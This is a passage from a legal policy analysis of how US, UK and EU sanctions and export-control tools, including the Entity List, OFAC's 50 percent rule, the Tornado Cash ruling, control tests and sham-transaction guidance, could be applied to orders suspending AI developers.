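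BIS can also describe a facility by what it does. One Entity List entry under India covers certain nuclear reactors not under international safeguards, along with fuel reprocessing and enrichment facilities. In January 2025 BIS removed three named Indian bodies from that entry and kept the descriptions. Exporters can apply the part about reactors because India has published a list of the civil facilities under safeguards. Suppliers have no comparable list of data centres where developers train large models, so they would have to guess which sites an entry for "any facility training a model above a certain size" covered.

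### Tornado Cash, which nobody could switch off

In August 2022 OFAC designated Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer that was neither clearly a person nor clearly anyone's property. A mixer pools deposits from many users so that outsiders cannot tell which deposit a later withdrawal came from. Tornado Cash runs on smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that carry out transactions automatically when a user triggers them. The Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen money. OFAC listed a website, 37 smart contracts and an address for donations. In November it replaced these with a new designation that included 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity run by its token holders.

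By then the developers had given up control of the main programs. In 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, they had made at least twenty smart contracts impossible for anyone, including themselves, to change or remove.

Six users sued, and in November 2024 they won in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The sanctions statute lets the President block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) gave "property" its ordinary meaning, something a person can own. An owner can normally exclude other people, but nobody could stop anyone from using these contracts, so OFAC had no power to block them.

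The government relied on OFAC's definition of property, which includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the unchangeable code had no second party to contract with. The trial judge had compared the code to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with money. Willett pointed out that a vending machine's owner can unplug it, whereas nobody could turn off the code. He also held that the code was a tool for providing a service rather than a service itself, since a service involves human effort.

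Under this reasoning, developers can put software beyond this sanctions power by permanently giving up control of it, even though that may be when the government is most worried. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" but said that only Congress could fix them.

Willett's reasoning covered only the unchangeable contracts, and he took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could designate. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that the reasoning would not apply to software that a group still has some control over.

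OFAC nevertheless took Tornado Cash off the SDN List altogether on March 21, 2025. According to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, the Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues" in using sanctions against activity within evolving technology. The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was now moot. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the users replied three days later that OFAC could not escape a judgment in this way.

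Unlike Tornado Cash's smart contracts, most commercial AI models have an owner who can turn them off. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 within hours. A model with published weights is more like Tornado Cash. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, and an order against the developer leaves every copy working. But each copy is on a machine that somebody controls and could wipe, which was not true of the smart contracts.

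An order should therefore forbid people from running or hosting the model, not merely list its name. If an entry names only software that nobody controls, nobody can comply on its behalf. The government could also face the argument that won in *Van Loon* if its power depended on blocking property. A statute that let the government regulate running a model would avoid that argument.

Even a lawful order may stop mainly harmless people. Willett noted that the sanctions did not prevent the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money, because the contracts kept running. The plaintiffs, who wanted to obey the law, included a man who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. An order against a freely copied model would probably have the same effect unless the government could also find the machines dangerous users were running it on.

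### Identifiers for an AI entry

An entry for an AI developer should start with the details that BIS gave for Zhipu, and add the name in its original script. Four other identifiers would help suppliers recognise the developer, but it could change some of them very quickly:

| Identifier | Use to a supplier | Time needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Company number | Identifies one company even after a change of name | Often days, by forming a new company |
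| Legal entity identifier | Identifies one company across countries and alphabets | Days, by using a new company |
| Cloud account number | Identifies one customer of one operator | Minutes |
| Data-centre address | Shows where the machines are | Months to move a large cluster; hours for a customer who rents elsewhere |

The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that companies use in financial transactions worldwide, would have avoided the problem of spelling Zhipu's name. But a company that doesn't trade in financial markets may not have one, and a front company would have a good reason not to apply. A supplier could ask large customers for the code and look more closely at those without it.

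OFAC's list of Ethereum addresses is the nearest precedent for listing cloud accounts. Both kinds of listing can be evaded by opening a new account or address, and a new address can be created almost at once. An account number is still very useful to the operator that issued it, which can look up the payment card, contact details and login records behind the account and search for other accounts that share them.

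The government should probably send account numbers to the operator privately. If it published them, the developer would learn which accounts officials had found and could move its work to the ones they had missed. The government could put the numbers in an is-informed letter to the operator, and give every other supplier the company's names, registration number and address in the public entry.

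## Reaching subsidiaries through ownership

An ownership rule would have spared BIS much of the work of listing Huawei's affiliates one by one. Under such a rule, restrictions on a named company automatically extend to every company in which the named company owns at least a set share. OFAC has had such a rule since 2008. BIS adopted its own in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later.

### OFAC's 50 percent rule

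Under the current rule, set out in OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), any entity "owned in the aggregate, directly or indirectly, 50 percent or more" by blocked persons is itself blocked, even if OFAC has never listed it. If a blocked person and an honest partner each own half of a joint venture, the whole venture is therefore blocked, and the honest partner loses the use of its property too.

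This result follows from how OFAC interprets an interest in property. Sanctions freeze any property in which a blocked person has an interest. OFAC treats a blocked person who owns half of a company as having an interest in everything the company owns, from its bank balance to its servers. Since that freezes all the company's property, OFAC treats the company itself as a blocked person.

The first version of the rule dates from February 14, 2008. According to the law firm White & Case, OFAC then presumed that a designated person had an interest in any entity in which it held 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. But OFAC informally told companies that they did not have to add together the stakes of different blocked persons. A company owned in equal thirds by three blocked persons would therefore not be blocked.

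OFAC changed its rule on August 13, 2014, and now adds together the stakes that blocked persons hold in a company. In an example from OFAC's FAQ 399, repeated by the law firm Morgan Lewis, blocked persons X and Y each own 25 percent of a company. The company is blocked because their stakes total 50 percent, even if OFAC sanctioned X and Y under different programmes. Under the 2008 version of the rule, the same company would have been free to trade.

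Aggregation would matter to an AI order if the government had suspended two developers and each owned a quarter of the same data-centre company. Adding their stakes together would stop the company from buying chips it could otherwise still buy, even if neither developer controlled it, and the innocent owners of the other half would share the loss. A drafter could aggregate only the stakes of targets that act together, but a chip supplier has no easy way to check whether they do.

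### Counting through a chain of companies

Blocked persons often own one company through another. OFAC assesses each link in the chain separately. In its FAQ 401, blocked person X owns 50 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B. A is blocked because X owns half of it, and B is blocked because A, now a blocked person itself, owns half of B. B is blocked even though multiplying the two shares would give X only 25 percent of it.

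Another example in the FAQ gives the opposite result. X owns 25 percent of A and 25 percent of B, and A and B each own half of company C. Multiplying the stakes again gives X 25 percent of C. But X's stakes in A and B are too small to block either company, so C has no blocked owner and is not blocked.

The table adds two more structures, worked out in the same way:

| Holdings | Company tested | X's share by multiplication | Share that OFAC counts | Result |
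|---|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | B | 25% | 50% | Blocked |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B; A and B each own 50% of C | C | 25% | 0% | Not blocked |
| X owns 50% of A and 10% of B; A owns 40% of B | B | 30% | 50% | Blocked |
| X owns 49% of A; A owns all of B | B | 49% | 0% | Not blocked |

This method follows from OFAC's reasoning about property. Once A is blocked, everything A owns is blocked property, including all its shares in B. Someone else's stake in A gives OFAC no reason to discount those shares.

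The link-by-link method also prevents owners from evading the rule by adding holding companies. Suppose X owns 70 percent of A and A owns 70 percent of B. X can normally outvote everyone else at both companies, yet its multiplied share of B is only 49 percent. If OFAC multiplied the percentages, X could take any subsidiary out of the rule by putting enough holding companies above it. Under the link-by-link method, if X owns half of the first company in a chain of ten and each company owns half of the next, the last is still blocked, even though X's multiplied share of it is about 0.1 percent.

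The weakness is that a 49 percent stake in a company does not count toward ownership of that company's subsidiaries. In the last row of the table, if X had cut its stake in A from 50 to 49 percent before the designation, neither A nor anything A owns would have been covered. A small sale at the top of a group can therefore exempt dozens of companies below it.

The rule also works only downwards, so owning a blocked person does not make a company blocked. If an order named a developer's research subsidiary, an ownership rule like OFAC's would not cover the parent, or a sister company that held the chips. To cover the whole group, the drafter has to name the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain.

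### BIS's "legally distinct" standard

BIS left out legally separate subsidiaries under what it called the "legally distinct" standard. It replaced that standard by rule in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

Under the old standard, the restrictions on all but three listed entities also applied only in the country under which BIS had listed them. If BIS listed a company under China, the listing did not cover the company's own sales office in Malaysia, even though the two were the same legal person. An exporter needed a licence to supply the office only if BIS had also listed the office, or if there was information that the goods were meant for the company in China.

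A listed company could therefore avoid the restrictions by using a new subsidiary. Kharon, which sells ownership research used to screen customers, gives the example of Shanghai Biren Technology, a Chinese AI chip company. BIS listed Biren and several named affiliates, but two more Biren subsidiaries were created after BIS published the rule, so the listing did not cover them.

Existing subsidiaries could also keep buying until BIS listed them too. BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese technology conglomerate, in March 2023. Kharon (2025) examined procurement records for Haucore, an Inspur subsidiary that BIS eventually listed. The records show Haucore receiving semiconductor manufacturing equipment from firms in California, Germany and the United Kingdom as late as the summer of 2024. In 2021, Haucore had supplied a laser diode to an institute within the academy that develops China's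 nuclear weapons. Steptoe's *New BIS 50% Rule Will Significantly Impact US Businesses Exporting Advanced Technology* calls such delays "ripe for exploitation".

### What the Affiliates Rule changed

BIS took the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent threshold, aggregation and link-by-link method from OFAC. It applied the rule to the Entity List, a separate list of military end users, and people whom OFAC has sanctioned under certain programmes. It also extended the restrictions across national borders, so the Malaysian sales office would need a licence too.

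OFAC's freeze is much the same for everyone on the SDN List, but Entity List entries differ in what they restrict. BIS therefore had to decide what happens when a company has two listed owners whose entries carry different terms. In its example, Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and Company B owns 15 percent. Suppliers need a licence to send A anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews those applications with a presumption of denial. To supply B, they need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS considers each application on its merits.

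A and B together own exactly half of C, so the rule covers C, and A's stricter terms apply. They would still apply if the shares were reversed, with A owning 15 percent and B owning 35 percent. If C owns half of another company, D, A's terms apply to D as well. BIS treats licence exceptions in the same way. If one listed owner qualifies for an exception and the other doesn't, nobody can use it to supply the company they own together.

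Applying the strictest owner's terms to a jointly owned company is the safe choice for BIS, but it could be harsh in an AI order. Suppose the government barred one developer from training any model and another only from offering a model to the public. A company they owned together could not train any model, even if the first developer had a very small stake. A drafter could limit this by applying the stricter terms only when the developer subject to them holds a minimum share.

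The Affiliates Rule covers only foreign entities, so it does not restrict a US company that a listed party owns outright. OFAC's rule applies to "any entity". An AI suspension order limited to foreign entities would have a serious gap. A listed foreign developer could set up a subsidiary in Delaware and have it rent an American data centre. The chips would never leave the country, so supplying them would not be an export. Other export rules could still apply if the subsidiary sent controlled technology to its parent, but the training run could go ahead.

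Subsidiaries can ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude them from their owner's entry if they pose no significant risk of passing goods to the owner. An exclusion changes the entry, so a single department can block it and keep a harmless subsidiary under restriction. The Entity List also includes addresses, and BIS exempted companies owned by unlisted tenants of those addresses. It reasoned that a subsidiary located elsewhere may not present the same risk as its parent's address.

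### Red Flag 29

BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter should resolve before it ships. The Affiliates Rule added red flag 29, which applies when an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of its customer but does not know how much. The exporter must find out the percentage. If it can't, it has to get any licence it would need to supply the listed owner, or find an exception that applies.

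| What the exporter knows about the customer | What follows under the Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|
| Listed parties own 50 percent or more | The exporter needs a licence on the strictest owner's terms |
| A listed party owns a share of unknown size | The exporter must find out, get any required licence or use an exception |
| Listed parties own a significant share below 50 percent | The exporter should make extra checks, but this share does not itself require a licence |
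| Nothing about the owners | The exporter ships at its own risk, and breaks the rule if the share is really 50 percent or more |

The last row describes strict liability, which means an exporter can break the rule without knowing it. BIS considers knowledge only when it sets the penalty. BIS needs strict liability because Red Flag 29 alone would reward carelessness. An exporter that investigates and finds a listed shareholder may have to stop the sale, while a rival that never looked would have no red flag to resolve. Strict liability gives the rival a reason to look, though perhaps a weak one if BIS is unlikely to discover the sale.

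If an exporter applies for a licence because it cannot find out what percentage the listed owners hold, it has to name those owners and explain what checks it made and why they failed. If BIS establishes that the listed owners' share is below half, it returns the application because no licence is needed. BIS may also publish its finding on its website so that other exporters don't have to repeat the work.

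A drafter could use the same approach for cloud operators. If doubt about ownership counts against the customer, an honest customer has good reason to show its share register. But Red Flag 29 applies only once the supplier has learned of a listed owner, and the supplier may never discover a developer that owns the customer through a nominee shareholder. An order could instead require operators to collect ownership records from every customer that rents more than a set number of chips. This would be a heavy burden for customers renting a few chips, but reasonable for the small number who rent thousands.

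### How many companies the rule would cover

Before BIS adopted the rule, Kharon searched for companies majority-owned by parties on the Entity List. It found thousands, in nearly 100 jurisdictions, while the list itself had 3,396 parties. Almost none of the subsidiaries had ever appeared on a government list.

Kharon sells the screening services that such a rule makes necessary, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the scale. Any such count depends on company records, so it will miss subsidiaries whose shareholder registers are secret and may include dormant companies that buy nothing. Kharon's figure also omits some of what the final rule covers, because BIS set the threshold at exactly half and included parties from two other lists. Even so, the figure makes it very likely that the rule would cover more companies than the Entity List names.

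BIS could miss many of a company's affiliates by listing them one at a time. The Wire China, a news magazine, reported that the Commerce Department had listed more than 140 Huawei subsidiaries since 2019, but that many of the company's overseas affiliates were still unlisted. Some newly covered companies would be easy to recognise. Sayari (2025), another screening vendor, gives the example of Harxon, a Chinese subsidiary of a listed company that exporters would already have considered high-risk.

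BIS expected the rule to produce only 245 extra licence applications a year and 35 requests for exclusion. Perhaps it thought that most exporters would drop a covered customer rather than apply, or that most covered customers buy little from the United States. The number of applications is therefore a poor guide to how much trade the rule would stop.

### Stakes just below 50 percent

No published study appears to measure how often owners cut their stakes to just below 50 percent to escape these rules. A researcher could compare shareholdings before and after a designation and look for an unusual number between, say, 45 and 49.9 percent. The result would need careful interpretation, because partners also settle on 49 percent for ordinary reasons, such as a local limit on foreign ownership. BIS said it was concerned about listed parties hiding their stakes but gave no figures.

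Under OFAC's FAQ 402, as Morgan Lewis explains, property frozen while blocked persons owned at least half of a company stays frozen after they sell enough to fall below that share. Whoever holds the property needs a licence to release it. US persons may do new business with the company, but they should first check that the sale was genuine.

If a suspension order worked like this, a cloud operator that had frozen a subsidiary's model weights would have to keep them frozen even after the target cut its stake from 60 to 45 percent. The subsidiary could open a new account, but it would have to resume training from any copies it had elsewhere.

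The Affiliates Rule offers no such protection because an Entity List entry doesn't freeze property. Once the listed owners' combined stake falls below half, the rule would apparently no longer require suppliers to get a licence to ship to the company. Suppliers would still have to treat a large remaining stake as a warning sign, and the End-User Review Committee could list the company by name if it met the usual test for listing.

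BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent. With a 25 percent threshold, a listed owner would have to give up much more of a company to free it from the rule. But suppliers would have to trace many more small shareholdings, and the rule would cover more companies that the listed owner can't direct.

### Is a fixed percentage worth having?

A fixed percentage is easy to apply when the facts are available, because a clerk with the share register doesn't have to judge who really runs the company. A clerk at another supplier should reach the same result. A new subsidiary comes under the restrictions on the day it is formed, with no committee vote. Banks and large exporters also have years of practice with OFAC's rule, which was one reason BIS chose the same threshold.

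An ownership rule is much less helpful when ownership is hidden. BIS acknowledged that in some jurisdictions ownership structures are opaque and reliable data is hard to get. It also accepted that tracing owners would take companies more time and money than searching for names. The US government combines its main restricted-party lists in one search tool, the Consolidated Screening List. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter could search it, find nothing and still need a licence.

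An ownership percentage also does not show who controls a company. A developer may own 49 percent of a company and appoint most of its directors, or own 51 percent and have agreed to leave management to its partner. BIS treats shared directors as a red flag, but they do not automatically bring a company under the rule.

Matthew Axelrod, who used to run export enforcement at BIS, told Kharon it was frustrating that a listed company could so easily set up an unlisted subsidiary. But he also thought that a 50 percent rule might lead BIS to list fewer companies, because each listing would affect the whole business below the listed company. The Defense Department might oppose a listing if it relied heavily on one part of that business.

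The same could happen with an AI developer whose parent also owns a hospital software company or a payment network. Officials might hesitate to name the parent if every company below it would lose its supplies. They would have less reason to hesitate if the order barred affiliates only from the AI activity the government wanted to stop. The hospital software company could then keep its ordinary computing services but not take over the training run.

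The case for an ownership rule is stronger for an order against a single developer than it was for BIS, because suppliers would be looking for one group instead of the affiliates of more than 3,000 parties. The government could publish a list of the subsidiaries it knew about, so that small cloud operators could find most subsidiaries by name, and use the 50 percent rule for the rest. It would also need a test of control for companies in which the developer owns less than half.

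### How a trade truce suspended the rule

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025, the day before BIS published it in the Federal Register. BIS issued a temporary licence that allowed continued transactions with affiliates in certain allied countries, and with some joint ventures that had American or allied partners, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025).

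On October 30 the United States and China reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the rule in return for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The suspension began on November 10 and, as Egan and colleagues point out, applied to affiliates of every listed company, including those with no connection to China. A subsidiary of a listed Russian arms supplier therefore benefited too.

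BIS wrote the suspension so that it would end automatically. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) removed the rule for one year and restored it on November 10, 2026. In late September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce. BIS then extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, in a notice published on November 9, the day before the rule was due to return. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS left the rule unchanged and did not consider the public comments on it. The rule will return after January 10 unless BIS acts again.

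Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do while the rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues despite the suspension. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2025 notice, which suspended the changes to part 732 of the regulations, where BIS had put Red Flag 29. Older duties continue, and BIS still encourages exporters who know that goods are going to an affiliate of a listed company to make sure the goods won't end up with the listed company.

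A suspension order that incorporated the Affiliates Rule by reference would have had the same problem. If an order of October 2025 had covered a foreign developer "and its affiliates under the Affiliates Rule", the developer's subsidiaries could have started buying chips again on November 10 without anyone deciding that the developer had become safer. OFAC's 50 percent rule stayed in force, so a sanctions designation would have continued to cover subsidiaries.

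The drafter should therefore write the ownership test into the order. A president could still give up the order in a negotiation, but to do so, officials would have to lift the restrictions on that specific developer. Suppliers would benefit too. National Law Review (2026) warns exporters that BIS could suspend, revise or reinstate the Affiliates Rule at short notice, and a cloud operator can't easily rebuild its customer checks each time that happens.

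## Reaching control without ownership, and companies restructured to escape

An ownership rule does not cover a company that a target runs without owning. The target may have cut its stake to 49 percent, put the shares in a nephew's name, or never held shares because it directs the company through a contract. OFAC can sanction such a company, but in most programmes it must name the company first. In Britain and the EU, control alone is enough for sanctions to apply, so English judges have had to consider whether Vladimir Putin controls every company in Russia.

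### "Owned or controlled by" and "acting for or on behalf of"

Most of the executive orders behind the SDN List let OFAC designate people for their ties to someone it has already blocked. OFAC can name a company "owned or controlled by" a blocked person, or anyone who has "acted or purported to act for or on behalf of" one, directly or indirectly.

OFAC can also sanction someone for acting on someone else's behalf. Unlike control, which concerns who can direct a company, this ground concerns what a person has done, so it can cover a lawyer or a relative, to whom ownership doesn't apply. In November 2022 OFAC used it against Nariman Gadzhiev, who arranged investments for his uncle, the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. U.S. Treasury (2022) described Kerimov as using a network of relatives. Because the ground covers people who "purported" to act for someone, OFAC probably doesn't have to prove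 that Kerimov authorised what Gadzhiev did.

OFAC relied on control rather than ownership to sanction companies linked to Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men. Potanin transferred a Cypriot company he owned, Sentimare Enterprises, to four Liechtenstein foundations, each with one of his four minor children as its sole beneficiary. He no longer owned Sentimare on paper, but the United States designated it and all four foundations in June 2024 because he controlled them, according to OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026).

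A company that meets either test is not blocked until OFAC acts. OFAC explains in FAQ 398 that the 50 percent rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control". If a blocked person owns 30 percent of a company and chooses all its directors, a US supplier may still do business with the company. But the supplier may not deal with the blocked person, even indirectly. OFAC gives the example of a contract that he signs on the company's behalf. A sanctioned founder could perhaps keep running an AI developer from the background if he let someone else handle the cloud contracts.

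A few US programmes do cover controlled companies automatically. National Law Review's *OFAC issues new guidance regarding entities owned one or more designated parties* gives the example of the Iran regulations, which apply to any entity that the Iranian government owns or controls.

Both grounds would be useful in a suspension order. Officials could add a front company by proving its tie to the target, without proving that the front company had trained anything dangerous. But they would have to find the company first, and a training run could finish before they did.

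### The British control test

Under UK sanctions regulations, an asset freeze extends automatically to any company that a sanctioned person controls or owns more than half of. A person controls a company if he has the right to appoint most of its board. Under a much looser test, he also controls it if it is reasonable to expect that he could, if he chose, get the company to follow his wishes in most cases or in significant respects, by any means, directly or indirectly. A&O Shearman's *UK OFSI and HMT publish insights from call for evidence on ownership* (2026) calls this "hypothetical control" because the test depends on what he could do.

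This wording covers a founder who has sold all his shares but whose old colleagues still follow his instructions. It might also cover a head of state who could make any company in his country obey.

The Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* in October 2023. National Bank Trust and another Russian bank had sued Boris Mints and others in London, alleging a conspiracy to enter into uncommercial transactions. The defendants wanted the case paused because of sanctions. As Harneys' *Landmark ruling by E&W Court of Appeal in the Mints Case* (2023) explains, the argument about control concerned the power that two sanctioned officials, Putin and the governor of Russia's central bank, held through their offices.

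The trial judge had treated control as a backstop to ownership and held that it did not extend to political office. According to Debevoise's *New Decision on UK Sanctions “Ownership and Control” Test* (2023), the Court of Appeal disagreed and read the test as covering any company in which a sanctioned person "calls the shots". The court accepted that, on this reading, Putin might control every company in Russia. Sir Julian Flaux said that a judge should not "put a gloss on the language" to avoid that result (quoted in WorldECR, 2023).

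His remarks on control were not necessary to decide the case, so they did not bind later courts. In *Court suggests all Russian companies may be subject to sanctions*, Simmons & Simmons still called them the most authoritative guidance available and advised companies to reconsider any narrower reading. The firm also thought the government had clearly not meant to impose comprehensive sanctions on Russia when it froze Putin's assets.

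The next month a High Court judge took a narrower view in *Litasco v Der Mond*. Der Mond, an African company that had bought crude oil, owed €44.4 million to Litasco, the Swiss trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil. Der Mond argued that sanctions prevented it from paying, partly because Putin controlled Litasco. According to the barristers' chambers 7KBW, Mr Justice Foxton said the test was better read as concerning "an existing influence" over the company's affairs, not a situation that the sanctioned person merely had the power to bring about.

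Foxton's reading avoids an absurd result, but it is hard to reconcile with a test based on what someone could do "if he chose". The distinction may be whether the person already has a working relationship with the company. A founder who telephones the engineers every week has existing influence even if he rarely gives an order, but a president who has never heard of the company does not.

The case also shows that a vague test may benefit debtors looking for a reason not to pay. Der Mond was such a debtor, and the High Court concluded that it simply lacked the foreign currency. An AI order with a loose control test could give customers and rivals a similar excuse to break contracts with companies unconnected to the target.

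A supplier can also be held liable for refusing a customer too readily. Shirley and Griffiths, in *The Catalan Sea*, describe a later dispute in which shipowners refused a cargo because they feared that a Mr Gutseriev controlled a company called Neftisa. The owners had no evidence that he still controlled it in November 2021, the relevant date, and the charterers' counterclaim succeeded. A suspension order should therefore make clear whether a cloud operator that refuses a customer in good faith is protected from such a claim.

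In November 2023 the British government issued guidance that it does not presume an official controls a private company merely because he has a leading role in the country's economic policy. The guidance left the regulations unchanged. In February 2026 the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), Britain's counterpart to OFAC, asked the public how the control test was working. Its *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) explained that companies had found control harder to apply than ownership. OFSI received 42 responses, and Global Sanctions' *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (2026) reports that respondents had the most trouble with Russian sanctions, state-linked entities, politically connected people and trusts.

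Britain nevertheless seems likely to keep the control test. According to Kingsley Napley (2026), the government regards it as a critical measure against evasion and does not plan to change its wording significantly. The government may instead change the ownership test by lowering the threshold to exactly half and adding together the stakes of different sanctioned people.

### The EU's list of signs

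The EU also treats control as enough, but the Council of the European Union's best-practice guidance lists signs that a bank can look for, such as the power to appoint most of the board, the right to use the company's assets, and a dominant influence, whether by contract or in fact. A company that shows any of these signs counts as controlled unless the facts of the case prove otherwise. Suppliers must then assume that anything they give the company will reach the sanctioned person, unless they can reasonably determine that it won't.

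A list like this would suit a suspension order better than the British wording, because a cloud operator could check most of the items. But board appointments are weak evidence of who directs a training run. Better evidence would be who can log in to the machines, who holds copies of the weights, who approves changes to the run and who pays the bill. The operator can see some of these in its own records.

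### OFAC's advisory on sham transactions

OFAC's 50 percent rule does not cover control, but OFAC has another way to reach owners who give up their shares only on paper. In the advisory that describes Potanin's foundations, published on March 31, 2026, OFAC defines sham transactions as transfers or arrangements by which blocked people "conceal—rather than genuinely extinguish—a continuing interest in property". Such a transaction does not end the interest, so the property stays blocked.

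One of OFAC's examples is an oligarch who transferred his private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Another, closer to the problem of an AI developer, is a company that OFAC had sanctioned for drug trafficking. Someone reincorporated it under a different name, with new nominal owners, and carried on the same business.

The advisory gives seven red flags. The right-hand column below adds examples of how a cloud operator might meet them.

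| OFAC's red flag | Possible example with an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Terms that make no commercial sense | The developer sells its weights for a fraction of what they cost to train |
| Transfer to family or close associates | The buyer's only director is the developer's former chief scientist |
| No clear purpose for the transfer | A property company with no engineers buys a frontier model |
| Needlessly complex structures involving higher-risk jurisdictions | Several holding companies own the buyer, in countries where it has no staff or machines |
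| Continued involvement of the blocked person | The developer's managers still approve changes to the training run |
| Transfer close to the designation | The cloud account changes hands in the week before the order |
| Evasive answers | The customer won't explain who directs its work |

OFAC says that no flag or combination of flags is conclusive, and that companies should consider all the circumstances. A sale to an unrelated buyer at a fair price in a competitive market would be good evidence that the transfer was real.

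OFAC is stricter about property in the United States or in the hands of a US person. It does not recognise an unauthorised transfer of a blocked interest in that property, even if the buyer is real and pays a fair price. The property stays blocked until OFAC permits the transfer or removes the blocked person from its list. According to Paul Weiss, an American law firm, OFAC's FAQ 402 also requires a blocked person's sale of shares to take place entirely outside US jurisdiction and without involving US persons.

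This could be the most useful part of the advisory for AI. Even if a developer signed sale agreements, an American cloud operator holding its frozen weights wouldn't have to judge whether a buyer was honest.

### Kerimov's investments

The advisory followed several cases involving Kerimov's money. His Heritage Trust was formed in Delaware in July 2017 to hold his American assets, before OFAC sanctioned him on April 6, 2018. Heritage owned Definition Services, a British Virgin Islands company, which owned Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership. OFAC learned in April 2021 that someone was about to transfer shares in an American company for the benefit of a blocked person, and it traced the shares to the trust. It blocked Heritage on June 23, 2022, when the trust held about $1.3 billion.

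GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, had been managing the shares. According to OFAC (2025), GVA's senior managers travelled to Kerimov's estate in France at least twice in 2016, once on his plane, to persuade him to invest. Kerimov invested $20 million through Prosperity. From then on GVA dealt with Gadzhiev, who passed on instructions from "the Investor".

A month after the sanctions, GVA received a legal opinion that Prosperity was not blocked, because no one on the SDN List nominally owned half or more of it. The lawyers also warned that Kerimov could not be involved in any sale, even indirectly. That December, GVA signed an agreement that moved the investment from Prosperity to Definition. It tried to sell the investment in 2019 and again in 2020, asking Gadzhiev for help or his views, and in 2021 it prepared to distribute the shares. By April 2021 the investment had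 grown to as much as $436 million. OFAC treated the agreement to move the investment and the three unsuccessful attempts to sell or distribute it as four violations.

OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the legal maximum. Of this, $214 million was for the four dealings and $1,988,868 was for answering a subpoena 28 months late. GVA had handed over about 173 documents and certified that its answer was complete, but later produced about 1,300 more.

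IPI Partners, a Chicago firm that builds and runs data centres, was a more sympathetic case. Definition committed $50 million to IPI's fund in two equal parts. A senior IPI official met Gadzhiev before the first commitment and Kerimov himself before the second (OFAC, 2025). After the designation, IPI asked a law firm whether it had to freeze Definition's account. The lawyers said no, because Kerimov did not formally own half of Definition. IPI also searched for the names of the people and companies involved and obtained written assurances that the money had no connection with anyone under sanctions.

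But IPI had not told its lawyers about the meetings, or that it knew Gadzhiev represented Kerimov. Over the next four years it had 51 dealings with Definition, including 20 profit distributions. It settled for $11,485,352, a fifth below the base penalty of $14,356,690. The following week, OFAC (2025) announced that a person who had served as fiduciary of a sanctioned oligarch's family trust would pay $1,092,000.

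Perfect ownership records for Definition would not have solved IPI's problem, because one of IPI's senior people had met with Kerimov in Nice. A cloud operator's sales team may similarly know who really runs a customer, while the compliance clerk sees only the registration form. An AI suspension order could require the operator to ask its sales staff what they know before it clears a customer with links to the target.

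### Does the 50 percent rule still draw a bright line?

The law firm Davis Polk thinks the advisory has eroded the rule. Before the advisory, a company could treat a business as unblocked if blocked people owned less than half of it, even if one of them controlled it. OFAC had deliberately chosen a rule that companies could easily apply. Davis Polk argues that in the Kerimov cases OFAC relied on the fact that he had supplied the money and could influence decisions, rather than on evidence that he had kept beneficial ownership.

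Davis Polk also compares the advisory with FAQ 402, OFAC's long-standing warning about sham sales. That warning seemed to cover someone who secretly kept his shares, but OFAC now refers to an "interest" of any kind. If influence counts as an interest, control can block a company automatically, which OFAC denies in FAQ 398.

Several of the red flags also have innocent explanations. Honest shareholders often sell close to a designation because of the designation itself. Rich people put money in trust for their children whether or not they expect sanctions. OFAC gives no example of how a company could investigate such a flag and safely conclude that the property was not blocked.

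OFAC says the advisory "supplements the 50 Percent Rule" by giving factors for checking whether a sale really happened, and that it does not have the force of law. In the IPI release, OFAC said that counting shares may still be enough in some cases, while opaque structures and proxies may call for more. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* accepts this and calls the rule "a floor, not a ceiling".

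WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* takes a middle position. It says OFAC is not necessarily abandoning the rule and could reconcile the two by arguing that a person can have a property interest without holding equity. It also predicts that the advisory will help OFAC show in future cases that companies had fair notice.

Davis Polk understates OFAC's defence on two points. First, the red flags are meant for property in which a blocked person had a "prior, documented interest", so a clerk whose customer never had a blocked owner can still rely on the share register. Second, although Davis Polk says the penalised firms had relied on legal advice, GVA's lawyers had warned it about the conduct that OFAC punished, and IPI's lawyers didn't have the most important facts.

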